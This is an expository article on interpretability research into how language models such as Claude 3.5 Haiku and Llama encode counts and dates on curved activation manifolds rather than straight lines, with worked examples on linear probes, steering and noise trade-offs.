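| Character count | 1 to 150 | Average activations after layer 2 | Six components hold 95% |
| Character count | 1 to 150 | Weights of the classification probe, after layer 1 | Six components hold 82% |
| Characters remaining | Under 40 | Subspace found with probes for each value | Two components hold 92% |
| Token length | 1 to 14 | Vectors for each length, from the embeddings | Three components hold 70% |
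| Characters remaining and next token length, late in the model | 1 to 15 each | Average activations at about 90% depth | Only moderate curvature |

The model represents the number of characters remaining almost entirely in two dimensions, where it forms a curve. Its range is about a quarter of the character count's. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the removal and replacement tests on these two dimensions, with similar results. The late-layer counts have the smallest ranges apart from token length, and they bend the least. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a smaller range needs fewer dimensions, which fits these cases.

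Token length doesn't fit as well. Token length has only 14 values, yet the first three components capture just 70 percent of the variance. The lengths lie around a circle in the first two components and oscillate along the third. One possible reason for the poorer fit is that short and long tokens also differ in other ways. For example, single-character tokens include many punctuation marks and digits, so sorting tokens by length may pick up variation unrelated to length. Token length is also a fixed property that the model looks up, like GPT-2's position vectors.

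The percentages are poorly suited to exact comparison because they come from different kinds of vector at different layers. For the character count alone, six components account for 95 percent of the variance in the average activations but only 82 percent in the probe's weights. Range doesn't explain this 13-point difference. As with the toy helix, the directions a probe uses need not match the path of the average activations.

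The choice of model matters too. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports that three components held at least 94 percent in most of the open models it covers. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) and *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) report similar curves in versions of Llama 3.1.

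The milder bend in the late layers could come from looking at a shorter stretch of the curve, since any short piece of a smooth curve looks fairly straight. The analysis of characters remaining covered values up to 40 in the earlier layers but only 1 to 15 in the late ones. It could also be that the model straightens its representation of the count before the final decision, which it makes by comparing the characters remaining with the length of the next word. The published comparison can't distinguish between these two explanations.

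The same kind of geometry appears in Haiku outside line breaking. Gurnee and colleagues found ringing in the model's representations of row and column numbers on a synthetic set of large tables. In three dimensions, both sets of representations followed a curve like the seam of a baseball.

### How nearly straight outputs add up to a curve

A model could count characters along a straight line. The attention in each layer consists of several parallel units called heads. Each head divides its attention among the current and earlier tokens, in shares that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of what it reads from them. Gurnee and colleagues describe a toy version in which a single head does all the counting:

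- The head gives a small, equal share of its attention to each token since the last newline, and the rest to the newline itself.
- From the newline, it reads a vector of zeros.
- From every other token, it reads a vector that always has the same direction, with a length proportional to the number of characters in the token.

If the head gives each token a 0.02 share of its attention and the line so far has ten tokens with 45 characters in total, the head's output has a length of 0.02 × 45 = 0.9. At 90 characters, the length would be 1.8, in the same direction. The outputs for different character counts therefore lie on a single ray from the origin. At 0.02 per token, the head can cover only 50 tokens, but other heads could cover later ones.

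In Haiku, several attention heads compute the character count together, and each is sensitive to a different part of the line. Gurnee and colleagues studied one head in layer 0 in detail. For about the first four tokens of a line, it attends only to the newline. During this stretch, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters and disfavours counts of 30 to 80, which is reasonable because three tokens average about 15 characters. The head then gradually moves its attention to the most recent four to eight tokens. Once it no longer attends to the newline, the line must contain about eight tokens, so the head's default estimate is 40 characters. If the tokens it attends to are short, it lowers the estimate to between 10 and 35, and if they are long, it raises it.

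Beyond that point, the head's output no longer indicates how much further along the line the token is. The output would be much the same for a line of 60 characters as for one of 120, apart from the correction for recent token lengths. Other heads make the same switch at different distances from the newline, so together they cover distances that this head can't distinguish.

The average output of each important head in layer 0 lies almost along a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is curved. A simplified case with two heads shows how this can happen. Suppose the first head's output grows from 0 to 1 along one direction as the count goes from 0 to 40, and then stays at 1. The second head's output stays at 0 until the count reaches 40, and then grows from 0 to 1 along a perpendicular direction by the time the count reaches 80. Their sum has these coordinates:

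| Character count | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 |

The path runs straight for 40 characters, turns 90 degrees and runs straight again. If the second head started before the first had finished, the corner would be rounded. More heads with other directions and starting points would add bends in more dimensions.

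In Haiku, five heads in layer 0 are enough to predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers raise this to 0.97. The layer 1 heads work similarly, but they can also use layer 0's estimate as input. Because that estimate lies on a curve, the output of each layer 1 head is also curved, and the combined curve becomes more complicated. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes after each of the first four layers and found that the vectors for nearby counts became easier to tell apart with each layer, while the ringing became stronger.

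This account leaves out the MLPs, which may still contribute some of the curve's shape. Gurnee and colleagues excluded them because the attention heads affect the character count four times as much as the MLPs do.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested their account of the heads by inserting text that might divert their attention. Some of the heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one. In lists of file changes produced by the version-control program Git, these heads attend to the marker "@@" instead, presumably because a line's text can start after it. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it there too. This disrupted the prediction of a newline, which originally had a probability of 0.79. They then tried 180 two-character insertions. A newline usually remained the most likely prediction,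 and the few insertions that disrupted it badly were mostly code symbols or other delimiters. The more an insertion drew the heads' attention away from the previous newline, the more it tended to affect the prediction. These results support the claim that the heads measure the line, but they don't test the shape of the encoding.

Several heads together also produce the curve for the number of characters remaining. These heads compare the character count with the line width by rotating one curve against the other, and each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the outputs of three such heads from the same layer. The first head's output varies most when there are 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remaining, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each output is almost one-dimensional. The first head gives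 similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the model couldn't tell these apart using that head alone. The sum of all three outputs is a two-dimensional curve on which the values are evenly spaced. Gurnee and colleagues had found one of these heads first and correctly predicted that others would be needed to produce the curve.

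## Can a linear probe succeed when the encoding is curved?

A linear probe scored 0.985 on the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the model encodes the count along a twisting curve. A probe can score this well on a helix because position along the helix's axis changes linearly with the quantity, but a probe can also succeed on a curve that has no such linear coordinate.

### A curve made only of waves

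Suppose a quantity x runs evenly from −1 to 1, and a model encodes it on a curve with one coordinate for every whole number n:

coordinate n = (1/n) × cos(nπ(x + 1)/2)

The first coordinate is half a wave, which falls from 1 at one end of the range to −1 at the other. The second is a full wave, the third is one and a half waves, and so on. The coordinates are uncorrelated, so they are the curve's principal components, and the variance of the nth is proportional to 1/n². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the first component accounts for 6/π², or about 61 percent, of the variance, compared with all of it for a straight line.

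Now train a linear probe on the first component alone. This component equals −sin(πx/2), which has a variance of 1/2. The variance of x is 1/3, and the covariance of the two is 4/π² in size, so the probe scores

R² = (4/π²)² / (1/2 × 1/3) = 96/π⁴ = 0.986

The score is so high because half a wave is nearly straight except close to its ends. Adding more components brings the probe closer to a perfect score:

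| Component | Share of the variance | R² of a probe on all components so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.9855 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.9855 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.9977 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.9977 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.9993 |

The even-numbered components don't help because they have the same value at x and −x. With every component included, R² is exactly 1.

The full curve is still far from straight. The squared distance between any two of its points is proportional to the difference between their values of x. So, by Pythagoras's theorem, for any three points in order, the step from the first to the second is at right angles to the step from the second to the third. If the curve encoded the counts from 1 to 150, each step from one count to the next would make an angle of 85 degrees with the direction the probe measures. The probe works because every step advances by the same small amount along that direction, and the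 rest of each step is in directions that don't affect its output.

The high scores that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for places and dates are therefore as consistent with a curve of this kind as with a straight line. Their results don't conflict with the curve in Haiku, but they aren't evidence that latitude lies on a curve.

### How a probe rebuilds a coordinate from waves

The example is artificial, but there is a reason to expect curves like it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive from word statistics that the principal components of some word embeddings are sine and cosine waves, with the slowest waves in the largest components. Their Proposition 4 explains why a linear probe can read a coordinate from such embeddings:

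1. A linear probe outputs a weighted sum of the components it receives, so here it outputs a weighted sum of waves.
2. Any reasonably smooth function can be built up from waves, including the simple function f(x) = x. This is its Fourier series.
3. The best probe on the first few components computes the first few terms of that series.
4. The probe's error is the sum of the terms it lacks, so the error shrinks as components are added.

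For a quantity with one coordinate, if the components include R different frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, the proposition guarantees that

1 − R² ≤ (6/π²) / R

where the R² on the left is the probe's score. Ten frequencies, or twenty components, are enough for a score of at least 0.94. For places, which have two coordinates, the error shrinks more slowly. Halving it takes about four times as many components, compared with twice as many for a single coordinate.

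The sizes of the components don't appear in this formula because the probe can give a small component a large weight. A wave with 1 percent of the variance is then as useful as one with 60 percent. In real activations, noise limits this, since a large weight also amplifies any noise in the component.

Karkada and colleagues prove the proposition for values evenly spaced around a closed loop, such as the months. A loop is harder than an open curve because x has to jump from its highest value to its lowest where the ends meet, and smooth waves fit a jump badly. With a single frequency, the loop is a plain circle and the best probe scores only 0.61, close to the 0.63 for the toy circle of ten numbers. The open curve in the worked example has no such jump, so a single component was enough to score 0.986.

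They tested the idea on the years 1900 to 2020, which form an open scale, using word embeddings they had trained on English Wikipedia. For each number of components, they ran 100 trials. In each trial, they trained a linear probe on 60 randomly chosen years to predict the year as a number, then tested it on another 60. The training error fell at the predicted rate as they added components, so each faster wave made the estimate of the date more accurate.

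Once the number of components reached 60, the probe had one weight for each training year and fitted them all exactly, but its error on the test years rose sharply. Penalising large weights, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, removed this spike.

### From R² to an error in characters

To see what an R² means in practice, it helps to convert it into a typical error:

typical error = √(1 − R²) × standard deviation of the quantity

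A probe's root-mean-square error is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the values, which is about 0.29 times the range if the values are evenly spread. For counts from 1 to 150, the standard deviation is 43.3, so an R² of 0.985 leaves an error of 0.122 × 43.3, or 5.3 characters. Reducing the error to one character would require an R² of 0.9995. By the same formula, the R² of 0.885 for release dates from 1950 to 2020 would mean an error of about 7 years if the works were evenly spread over that period.

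The same error produces a different R² over a different range, because the formula depends on the standard deviation. An error of 5 characters gives an R² of 0.987 for counts from 1 to 150, but only 0.81 for counts from 1 to 40. So a higher R² for one quantity than for another may only reflect a wider range.

A typical error also doesn't show where the largest errors occur. If we extend the worked example so that x covers counts from 1 to 150, the probe on the first component has a typical error of 5.2 characters. The example contains no noise, so all of this error comes from the curve. The probe predicts 15 for a count of 1 and 136 for a count of 150. Its predictions for 145 and 150 differ by only a third of a character, so it would be useless near the end of a long line, where the count matters most.

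The match with Haiku's 5.3 characters is a coincidence. Haiku's classification probe had about the same error, and bends in the curve shouldn't affect that kind of probe much, so Haiku's error is probably mostly noise, as Gurnee and colleagues concluded. Plotting the probe's average error at each value is one way to tell noise from bending. Noise averages out, while bending leaves a regular pattern, such as readings that are too high at one end and too low at the other.

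### How many values can a linear readout handle?

Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, approach linear probes from another side. They ask how many values of a quantity a network can store before no linear readout can recover them all. They take P values and a network with N dimensions. Each value has a whole cloud of activations, because other features of the input vary while the value stays the same. (They call each cloud a manifold, so in their paper the word doesn't mean the curve that runs through the different values.) A readout w succeeds if, for every activation h in the cloud for value y,

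|w·h − y| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest error allowed. The regression capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which such a readout still exists.

In the simplest case, where each cloud is a single point in a random position and ε is zero, the capacity is exactly 1. A linear readout can then assign any numbers to as many points as there are dimensions. The smallest Llama 2 has 4,096 dimensions, so a probe could fit 150 average activations perfectly even if they were scattered at random. To show that the activations have any order, a researcher has to leave out some values when fitting the probe and check that it predicts them. Scattered points would fail that check, but points on a smooth curve could pass it as easily as points on a line.

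Slatton and colleagues find that when the clouds are spheres, capacity falls as their radius or number of dimensions grows, and rises with the allowed error, measured relative to the spread of the values. In this theory, then, a quantity is hard to read mostly because of the other variation around each value. The theory doesn't describe how bending affects readout, because it assumes that the centres of the clouds are placed at random, whereas centres along a curve are in order.

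A second version of their measure works on recorded data and makes no assumption about where the clouds lie. It projects the data onto fewer and fewer random dimensions until a readout exists only half the time, then divides the number of values by the number of dimensions left. Slatton and colleagues applied it to recordings from macaques looking at objects of varying size and position. For all three quantities they tested, capacity was higher in visual area V4 than in the raw pixels, and higher still in area IT, a later stage of visual processing. The measurement doesn't require knowing the shape of the code and doesn't reveal it.

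### What a successful probe establishes

If a linear probe can predict values it was not trained on, one weighted sum of the activation is enough to recover the quantity. Attention heads and MLP neurons also begin by taking weighted sums of the activation, so a later layer could obtain a quantity such as latitude in a single step, whatever shape the encoding has.

A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the quantity. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes this point and describes two common checks. In a control task, researchers train the same kind of probe on words with random labels, and a good score suggests that the probe can memorise. In the other check, they remove the probe's direction from the activations, much as Gurnee and colleagues removed the character count in Haiku.

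A linear probe's success also doesn't show that training produced the encoding. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two hidden coordinates through a fixed set of random waves and then through a small neural network with random weights. About 100 units were enough for a linear probe to recover both coordinates almost perfectly, although only the probe had been trained. A wide random network computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth target.

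In practice, training does improve the probe's fit. Kutluozen and colleagues also probed DINOv3, an image model, for the positions of people and animals in simple drawings. The R² was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for an untrained copy, though the copy reached 0.66 when they tuned the probe's penalty for it. An untrained copy of a language model would also be a useful baseline for probes of dates and places.

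Linear probes can also miss a lot of structure. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that linear probes succeeded in 1,445 of 1,620 cases on arithmetic in three language models. In addition problems, the strongest pattern outside the dimensions the probes used was on average 6 to 8 times the level expected from noise. Some of this could be curvature in the encodings, but it could equally be unrelated information.

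### Testing for a straight line

A more direct approach is to run the regression backwards. A probe predicts the quantity from the activation. Kutluozen and colleagues propose also predicting the activation from the quantity, and measuring what share of the activation's variance a straight-line fit explains. They call this the reverse R². For noise-free shapes it can be calculated exactly:

| Shape | R² of a linear probe | Reverse R² | Variance in the first component |
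|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Toy circle | 0.63 | 0.32 | 50% |
| Toy helix | 1 | 0.47 | 55% |
| Curve made of waves | 1 | 0.60 | 61% |

The probe gives three of these shapes the same score, while the reverse R² picks out the line.

On real activations, a low reverse R² can also come from variation unrelated to the quantity. DINOv3 scored only 0.18 for object positions, against 0.02 for the untrained copy, but most of the variation in an image model's activations comes from things other than position. To test for bending, a researcher should first average the activations for each value, which removes most of the unrelated variation. Averaging does not remove anything that changes along with the quantity, as musical genre does with release date.

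Kutluozen and colleagues also divide the reverse R² by the highest score possible for the data, to make different models comparable. For a single quantity, that maximum is the share of variance in the first principal component. This correction would be a mistake in a test for straightness, because the curve made of waves would score 0.60/0.61, or 0.99, and look like a line.

A second test compares the direct distance between two points with the distance along the encoding. The two are equal if the encoding is straight, and the direct distance is shorter if it is curved. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They used questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as which letter comes four after M. They averaged the layer 28 activations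 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

They then did the same for the model's output, which is a list of probabilities for the possible answers. When the right answer is Friday, for example, the model also gives some probability to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs for neighbouring days are similar. The outputs also form a curve, and distance along this curve measures how different the model's outputs are for two answers.

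Distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.999 with distances along the output curve for both letters and ages. Direct distances between the same activations correlated with the output distances at 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. If the model encoded age on a straight line, the two kinds of activation distance would be identical, and so would their correlations with output distance.

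The figure for ages indicates a very strong bend, because correlation is not very sensitive to bending. On the curve made of waves, direct distance has a correlation of 0.97 with the difference in x, even though every step is at right angles to the next. A more sensitive check is to double the difference in x and see how much the distance grows. It doubles on a straight line but grows by a factor of only 1.41 on that curve.

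### Steering along the curve and across it

The remaining tests use the model itself to read the activation. Suppose a researcher finds the average activation for each of two values and takes the midpoint of the straight line between them. If the encoding is straight, this midpoint is the activation for the middle value, and the model should process it as that value.

A linear probe cannot test whether the midpoint between two encodings represents the value halfway between them, because its reading there is always the average of its readings at the two ends, whatever the shape of the encoding. On the curve made of waves, the probe reads the midpoint between the encodings of x = −1 and x = 1 as 0. But that midpoint is equally far from every point on the curve, so a later layer that decoded it by finding the nearest point would not favor 0 over any other value.

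Wurgaft and colleagues tested steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. For every pair of answers, they replaced Llama's activation with 50 points along a path from one answer to the other and recorded the output at each point, averaging over 16 prompts. They did this with a straight path and with a path along the fitted curve. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team works, describes the path from Monday to Friday. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday in turn. Along the straight path, words that aren't days of the week were at times more likely than the days.

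Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance from each output to the nearest output on the curve fitted to the model's normal answers, then added up these distances along the path. A lower total means more natural behaviour.

| Answers | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation with output distances, direct | Deviation when steering along the curve | Deviation when steering in a straight line |
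|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Straight paths deviated 2.8 times as much on average. The results for letters and ages matter most here because these scales don't repeat, so they don't require a loop.

The main evidence that the encoding is curved is that the straight path failed. If the encoding were straight, that path would have passed through the average activation for every answer and worked as well as the curved path. The curved path's success is weaker evidence. The curve was fitted through those averages, so we would expect the model to answer "Wednesday" when it receives the average activation for Wednesday.

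Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a test that didn't assume the curve. They chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. These activations lay closer to the fitted curve than a straight path did. For letters, the fit to the curve had an R² of 0.78, compared with 0.23 for the straight path. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24, so the search only partly recovered the curve.

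Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, ran a similar comparison with a quantity that the model has to estimate. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 and a mean between 300 and 700. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the true distribution. The average activations for the different means lay on a smooth curve.

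The next experiment tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 moved the predictions towards 500 but made them much more spread out. Pushing the activations along a linear probe's direction also distorted the predictions. Following the curve instead kept the spread close to 100.

Averaging the log-probabilities of two bell curves of equal width gives a third bell curve of the same width, centred halfway between them. A model could therefore have avoided this failure by storing its predictions so that the straight path worked, but Llama 3.2 evidently doesn't store them that way.

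Sarfati and colleagues report another, weaker sign of bending. They trained a probe to separate a mean of 300 from one of 350, and it did worse on pairs further along the scale. But their probes had no adjustable constant, so the cut-off between the two classes stayed fixed. A cut-off between 300 and 350 would put 600 and 650 on the same side even if the encoding were straight.

These experiments compare steering along a curve with steering along a straight path, which the interventions on Haiku's character count and on release years in Llama 2 did not do. But both teams steered close to the model's output, one at layer 28 of 32 and the other at the last layer. There the activation has to give every possible answer its own probability, and that alone may require a curve. The encoding of a song's release date halfway through the model doesn't have to meet this requirement.

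The nearest evidence for recalled facts comes from Heinzerling and Inui, who shifted Llama 2's activations along straight directions and found that the answers often changed in jumps. This would happen if the encoding were curved and the straight path left the curve, or if the encoding were a straight line with unevenly spaced values. Repeating the experiment along a path through the average activations for successive birth years would help distinguish these explanations, since that path would match the direct one if the encoding were straight.

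## Why do a wide range and fine resolution favour a curve?

According to Gurnee and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts on a curve because it has to tell many of them apart, and doing this on a straight line would require very long vectors. This reasoning isn't specific to characters, so it may also explain why some quantities lie on lines and others on curves.

### Why a line gets long

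The argument has five steps:

1. Activations contain noise, meaning anything that shifts the activation when the quantity hasn't changed, such as interference from other features.
2. A later layer can only tell 41 from 42 reliably if the vectors for 41 and 42 differ by more than the noise. Call the smallest sufficient distance δ.
3. On a straight line these distances add up. If the line starts at the origin and neighbouring values are δ apart, the vector for 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for 1.
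4. The model must therefore either use very long vectors or shrink δ and confuse neighbouring values. Gurnee and colleagues call such a large spread of lengths "problematic for transformer computations".
5. On a curve, neighbours can stay δ apart while all the vectors keep similar lengths, because the curve can turn back towards where it came from.

The length of the line depends on the number of distinguishable steps, which is the range divided by the resolution. A model that needed latitude only to the nearest 10 degrees would divide its 180-degree range into 18 steps, whereas counting 150 characters one by one requires 150 steps.

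### 150 values on a line, a circle and two circles

If a straight line represents the counts from 1 to 150, with neighbouring counts one unit apart, centring it at the origin keeps the vectors as short as possible. The longest vectors, at the two ends, then have a length of 74.5.

A circle with 150 points one unit apart has a circumference of about 150, so its radius is 150/(2π), or about 24. A line of N values extends N/2 from its centre, while a circle of N values has a radius of N/(2π), so the ends of the line are π times as far from the centre as the points on the circle, whatever N is.

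Two circles in four dimensions do much better. As the count n goes from 1 to 150, let the activation go once round the first circle and five times round the second. If both circles have radius a, the coordinates are

a cos θ, a sin θ, a cos 5θ, a sin 5θ, where θ = 2.4° × n

The arithmetic is as follows:

- Each vector has length √(a² + a²) = 1.41a.
- For each radian that θ turns, the activation moves a distance a on the first circle and 5a on the second. These movements are perpendicular, so together they come to √(1 + 25) × a = 5.10a.
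- A full loop is 2π radians, so the whole curve has length 2π × 5.10a = 32a.
- To fit in 150 steps of one unit, a must be 150/32 = 4.7, and each vector then has length 1.41 × 4.7 = 6.6.

The line needed vectors more than eleven times as long for the same distance between neighbours.

The two circles work like the hands of a clock. Neighbouring counts are 0.98 apart on the fast circle, which provides nearly all of the resolution. But 10, 40, 70, 100 and 130 all share one position there, just as the minute hand is in the same place at ten past one and ten past two. On the slow circle, neighbouring counts are only 0.2 apart, but counts that differ by 30 are 5.5 apart, which is enough to show which turn of the fast circle the activation is on.

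Two turns of the curve come no closer to each other than 5.4 units, at counts that differ by 29. A later layer that picks the nearest point on the curve would confuse neighbouring counts if noise moved the activation by half a unit, but would pick the wrong turn only if noise moved it by 2.7 units.

The circle and the two-circle curve are both closed loops, so 150 sits next to 1, and a model that confused the two would badly misjudge the length of a line. Leaving a sixth of the loop empty keeps the ends apart and raises the vector lengths only from 24 to 29 for the circle and from 6.6 to 8.0 for the two-circle curve.

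### More turns, closer together

The vectors could be shorter still if the curve made more turns. Any curve built from these two circles lies on a doughnut-like surface of area (2πa)². In *Curves on Flat Tori and Analog Source-Channel Codes*, Campello, Torezzan and Costa (2013) studied such curves as a way to send a number over a noisy channel. They showed that the curve's length times the gap between its turns, measured along the surface, equals this area. So if the radius stays fixed, doubling the length halves the gap.

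For the 150 counts, with neighbours always one unit apart, the options look like this:

| Turns round the second circle | Length of each vector | Closest distance between turns | Difference between the counts there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as a single circle) | 23.9 | No other turn | – |
| 3 | 10.7 | 12.9 | 48 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 29 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 15 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 10 |

With fifteen turns, 50 is closer to 60 than to 51, so the curve is useless for counting. The maximum number of usable turns depends on the noise and on how many dimensions the model can use for the curve.

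### What normalisation does to a long line

Rescaling the activation to a standard length makes the steps along a long line very uneven. Suppose the part of the activation that doesn't encode the count has length 20 and is perpendicular to the line. In the middle of the line, the step from one count to the next turns the activation by 2.9 degrees. At either end, it turns the activation by only 0.2 degrees, because the activation already points almost entirely along the line. After rescaling, 149 and 150 would be about fifteen times harder to tell apart than 75 and 76. On the two-circle curve, every step turns the activation by 2.7 degrees.

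A long line also weakens the other features in the activation. At the ends of the line, the full activation has length 77, so rescaling leaves those features with about a quarter of the strength they would have without the count. With the two-circle curve, they keep 95 percent. Gurnee and colleagues don't explain why long vectors are a problem, but this is one likely reason.

Making the line longer doesn't help much, because a rescaled line can turn the activation through at most 180 degrees (π radians). Spread evenly over 150 values, that would be 1.2 degrees per step, but the steps can't all be equal. The smallest step is largest when the rest of the activation is about as long as half the line, and even then the end steps turn the activation by only 0.39 degrees. A curve has no such limit, and the two-circle curve on its own winds through about 1,300 degrees.

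### Landing on the wrong turn

If a curve's turns are close together, a small amount of noise can move the activation onto another turn and cause a large error, whereas on a line the same noise always causes a small error.

On the curve with ten turns, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction puts the nearest point on the wrong turn about once in 4,600 readings, and the typical error is 0.3 characters. If the noise rises to 0.5, about 14 percent of readings land on the wrong turn and are off by about 15 characters, which raises the typical error to 5.6. The error therefore grows nearly 20 times when the noise grows 2.5 times, whereas on a straight line it would rise only from 0.2 to 0.5. The curve with five turns would also avoid this jump in error, since noise of 0.5 would put the nearest point on the wrong turn less than once in ten million readings.

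Claude Shannon (1949) described this problem in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, treating a radio signal as a point in a many-dimensional space where the squared distance from the origin is proportional to the signal's energy. If a transmitter sends a single number, the point traces a curve as the number changes, and limited power keeps that curve inside a sphere. Noise blurs each point by a fixed amount, so a longer curve gives a more accurate reading. To make the curve as long as possible, the transmitter should wind it back and forth through the sphere.

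Shannon noted that this works only up to a critical level of noise, beyond which the receiver can't tell which portion of the line the message came from. He called this a threshold effect and argued that it affects any system that tries to use the full capacity of its extra dimensions. A language model is closely comparable, because rescaling limits the length of an activation much as power limits a signal. However, nobody has measured δ for the character count, while an engineer can measure the noise on a radio channel.

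### Wrong turns in the brain

Neuroscientists have worked out the same trade-off for groups of neurons. Kim, Fiete and Schwab (2020), in *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes*, analysed neurons that each respond to a limited stretch of a quantity, much like the ten character-count features in Haiku. As the quantity changes, the activity of the whole group moves along a curve. If each neuron responds to a narrower stretch, the curve gets longer and small errors shrink. But the curve also passes closer to the origin, where no neurons fire, and if noise pushes the activity there, a reader of the code has to guess. The average squared error is roughly

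(squared error on the right part of the curve) × (1 − p) + (squared error after a jump) × p

where p is the probability of a jump. A common way to choose the best width uses Fisher information, which measures only the small errors. By that measure, the stretches should shrink in proportion to 1/N as the number of neurons N grows. Once Kim and colleagues included the jumps, the best width shrank more slowly, in proportion to log(N)/N. Their simulations of short-term memory had the same two kinds of error. With broad connections between neurons the stored value drifted slowly, and with narrow ones it drifted less but occasionally leapt somewhere else.

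Grid cells are closer to the two-circle curve. These neurons in mammals' brains fire at regularly spaced places as the animal moves. The cells in one group share a spacing, so the group works like a circle that the animal's position goes round many times, and the group alone can't show which repeat the animal is on. Combining groups with different spacings can identify the repeat. Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011, *Nature Neuroscience*) simulated 12 groups, with spacings between 30 and 74 centimetres, representing positions across 300 metres. They estimate that, with realistic numbers of neurons, the error in position would be about a hundredth of the error from the same number of neurons that each fire in only one place.

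Twelve groups could cover a far longer distance than 300 metres. Sreenivasan and Fiete explain that the unused capacity keeps the turns of the curve apart, so noise rarely moves the position from one turn to another. The code loses some fine precision in exchange.

*Multi-Scale Codes in the Nervous System* (2013) simulated groups of neurons that encode the same quantity at successively finer scales, with a safety factor for the margin between one scale and the next. A safety factor of 6 was just enough, but at 5 large errors began to accumulate.

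### What the argument predicts

If a quantity has few distinguishable steps, the model can encode it along a straight line without long vectors. Ten values on a centred line extend only 4.5 steps from the centre, which is shorter than the vectors that the two-circle curve needs for 150 values, so bending the line would gain little.

The advantage of a curve grows with the number of steps. With 600 values, a line would need vectors up to 300 long. A two-circle curve with ten turns would need vectors of length 13.4, and its turns would still be 5.9 apart. When the number of steps quadruples, the line becomes four times as long, while the vectors on the curve only double in length.

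The argument therefore predicts a stronger tendency to curve as the number of steps rises, but it gives no number at which a line should become a curve. The shorter counts in Haiku mostly fit this prediction, but token length lies on a curve despite having only 14 values. A line can work when there are few steps, but something else may still cause the representation to curve.

### Do dates have few steps?

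A probe's R² gives a rough estimate of the number of steps, meaning the range divided by the probe's typical error. If the values are evenly spread, this is 3.46/√(1 − R²). The character count in Haiku, with an R² of 0.985, has about 28 steps, and the release dates in Llama 2, with an R² of 0.885, have about 10. World latitude and longitude, with an R² of 0.911, have about 12, though places are far from evenly spread. The character count, which researchers found on a curve, has more steps than the quantities reported on lines, as expected if a wide range and fine resolution favour a curve.

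However, this comparison is weaker than it looks, because a probe for release dates makes errors partly when Llama 2 doesn't know when an obscure song came out. Those errors are a poor measure of how finely it encodes the dates it does know. For a famous person it can give the exact year, as it did for Karl Popper. If it encoded every year from 1000 BC to AD 2000 that finely on one scale, there would be 3,000 steps, and a centred line would extend 1,500 steps in each direction. It could avoid needing such a long line by keeping a rough date on a line and the exact digits somewhere else.

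The argument helps explain why the same quantity turns up on both lines and curves. When a text contains the word "1987", the model has the exact year, and a century of such years has 100 steps. Years written out like this lie on a curve in GPT-2. Release dates that a model recalls are less precise, so a line would be enough for them. But Modell found that release dates in Llama 2 also lie on a curve. Either Llama 2 encodes them more finely than the probe's error suggests, or the curve has a cause other than the number of steps.

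### Could the vectors simply grow?

A long line causes fewer problems when the rest of the activation is also long. In the earlier example the rest had length 20, so a line reaching 75 dominated the activation. If the rest had length 500, steps at the ends of the line would turn the activation only 2 percent less than steps in the middle, and rescaling would weaken the other features by only about 1 percent. Gurnee and colleagues don't report how large the noise is compared with the whole activation, so it isn't clear which case is closer to Haiku.

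Part of the reason is that a model has to store many quantities at once, and it could accommodate one long line more easily than a hundred. The vectors on a centred line of 150 values have a typical length of 43, so a hundred such quantities in perpendicular directions would have a combined length of about 430. A hundred two-circle curves would have a combined length of 66.

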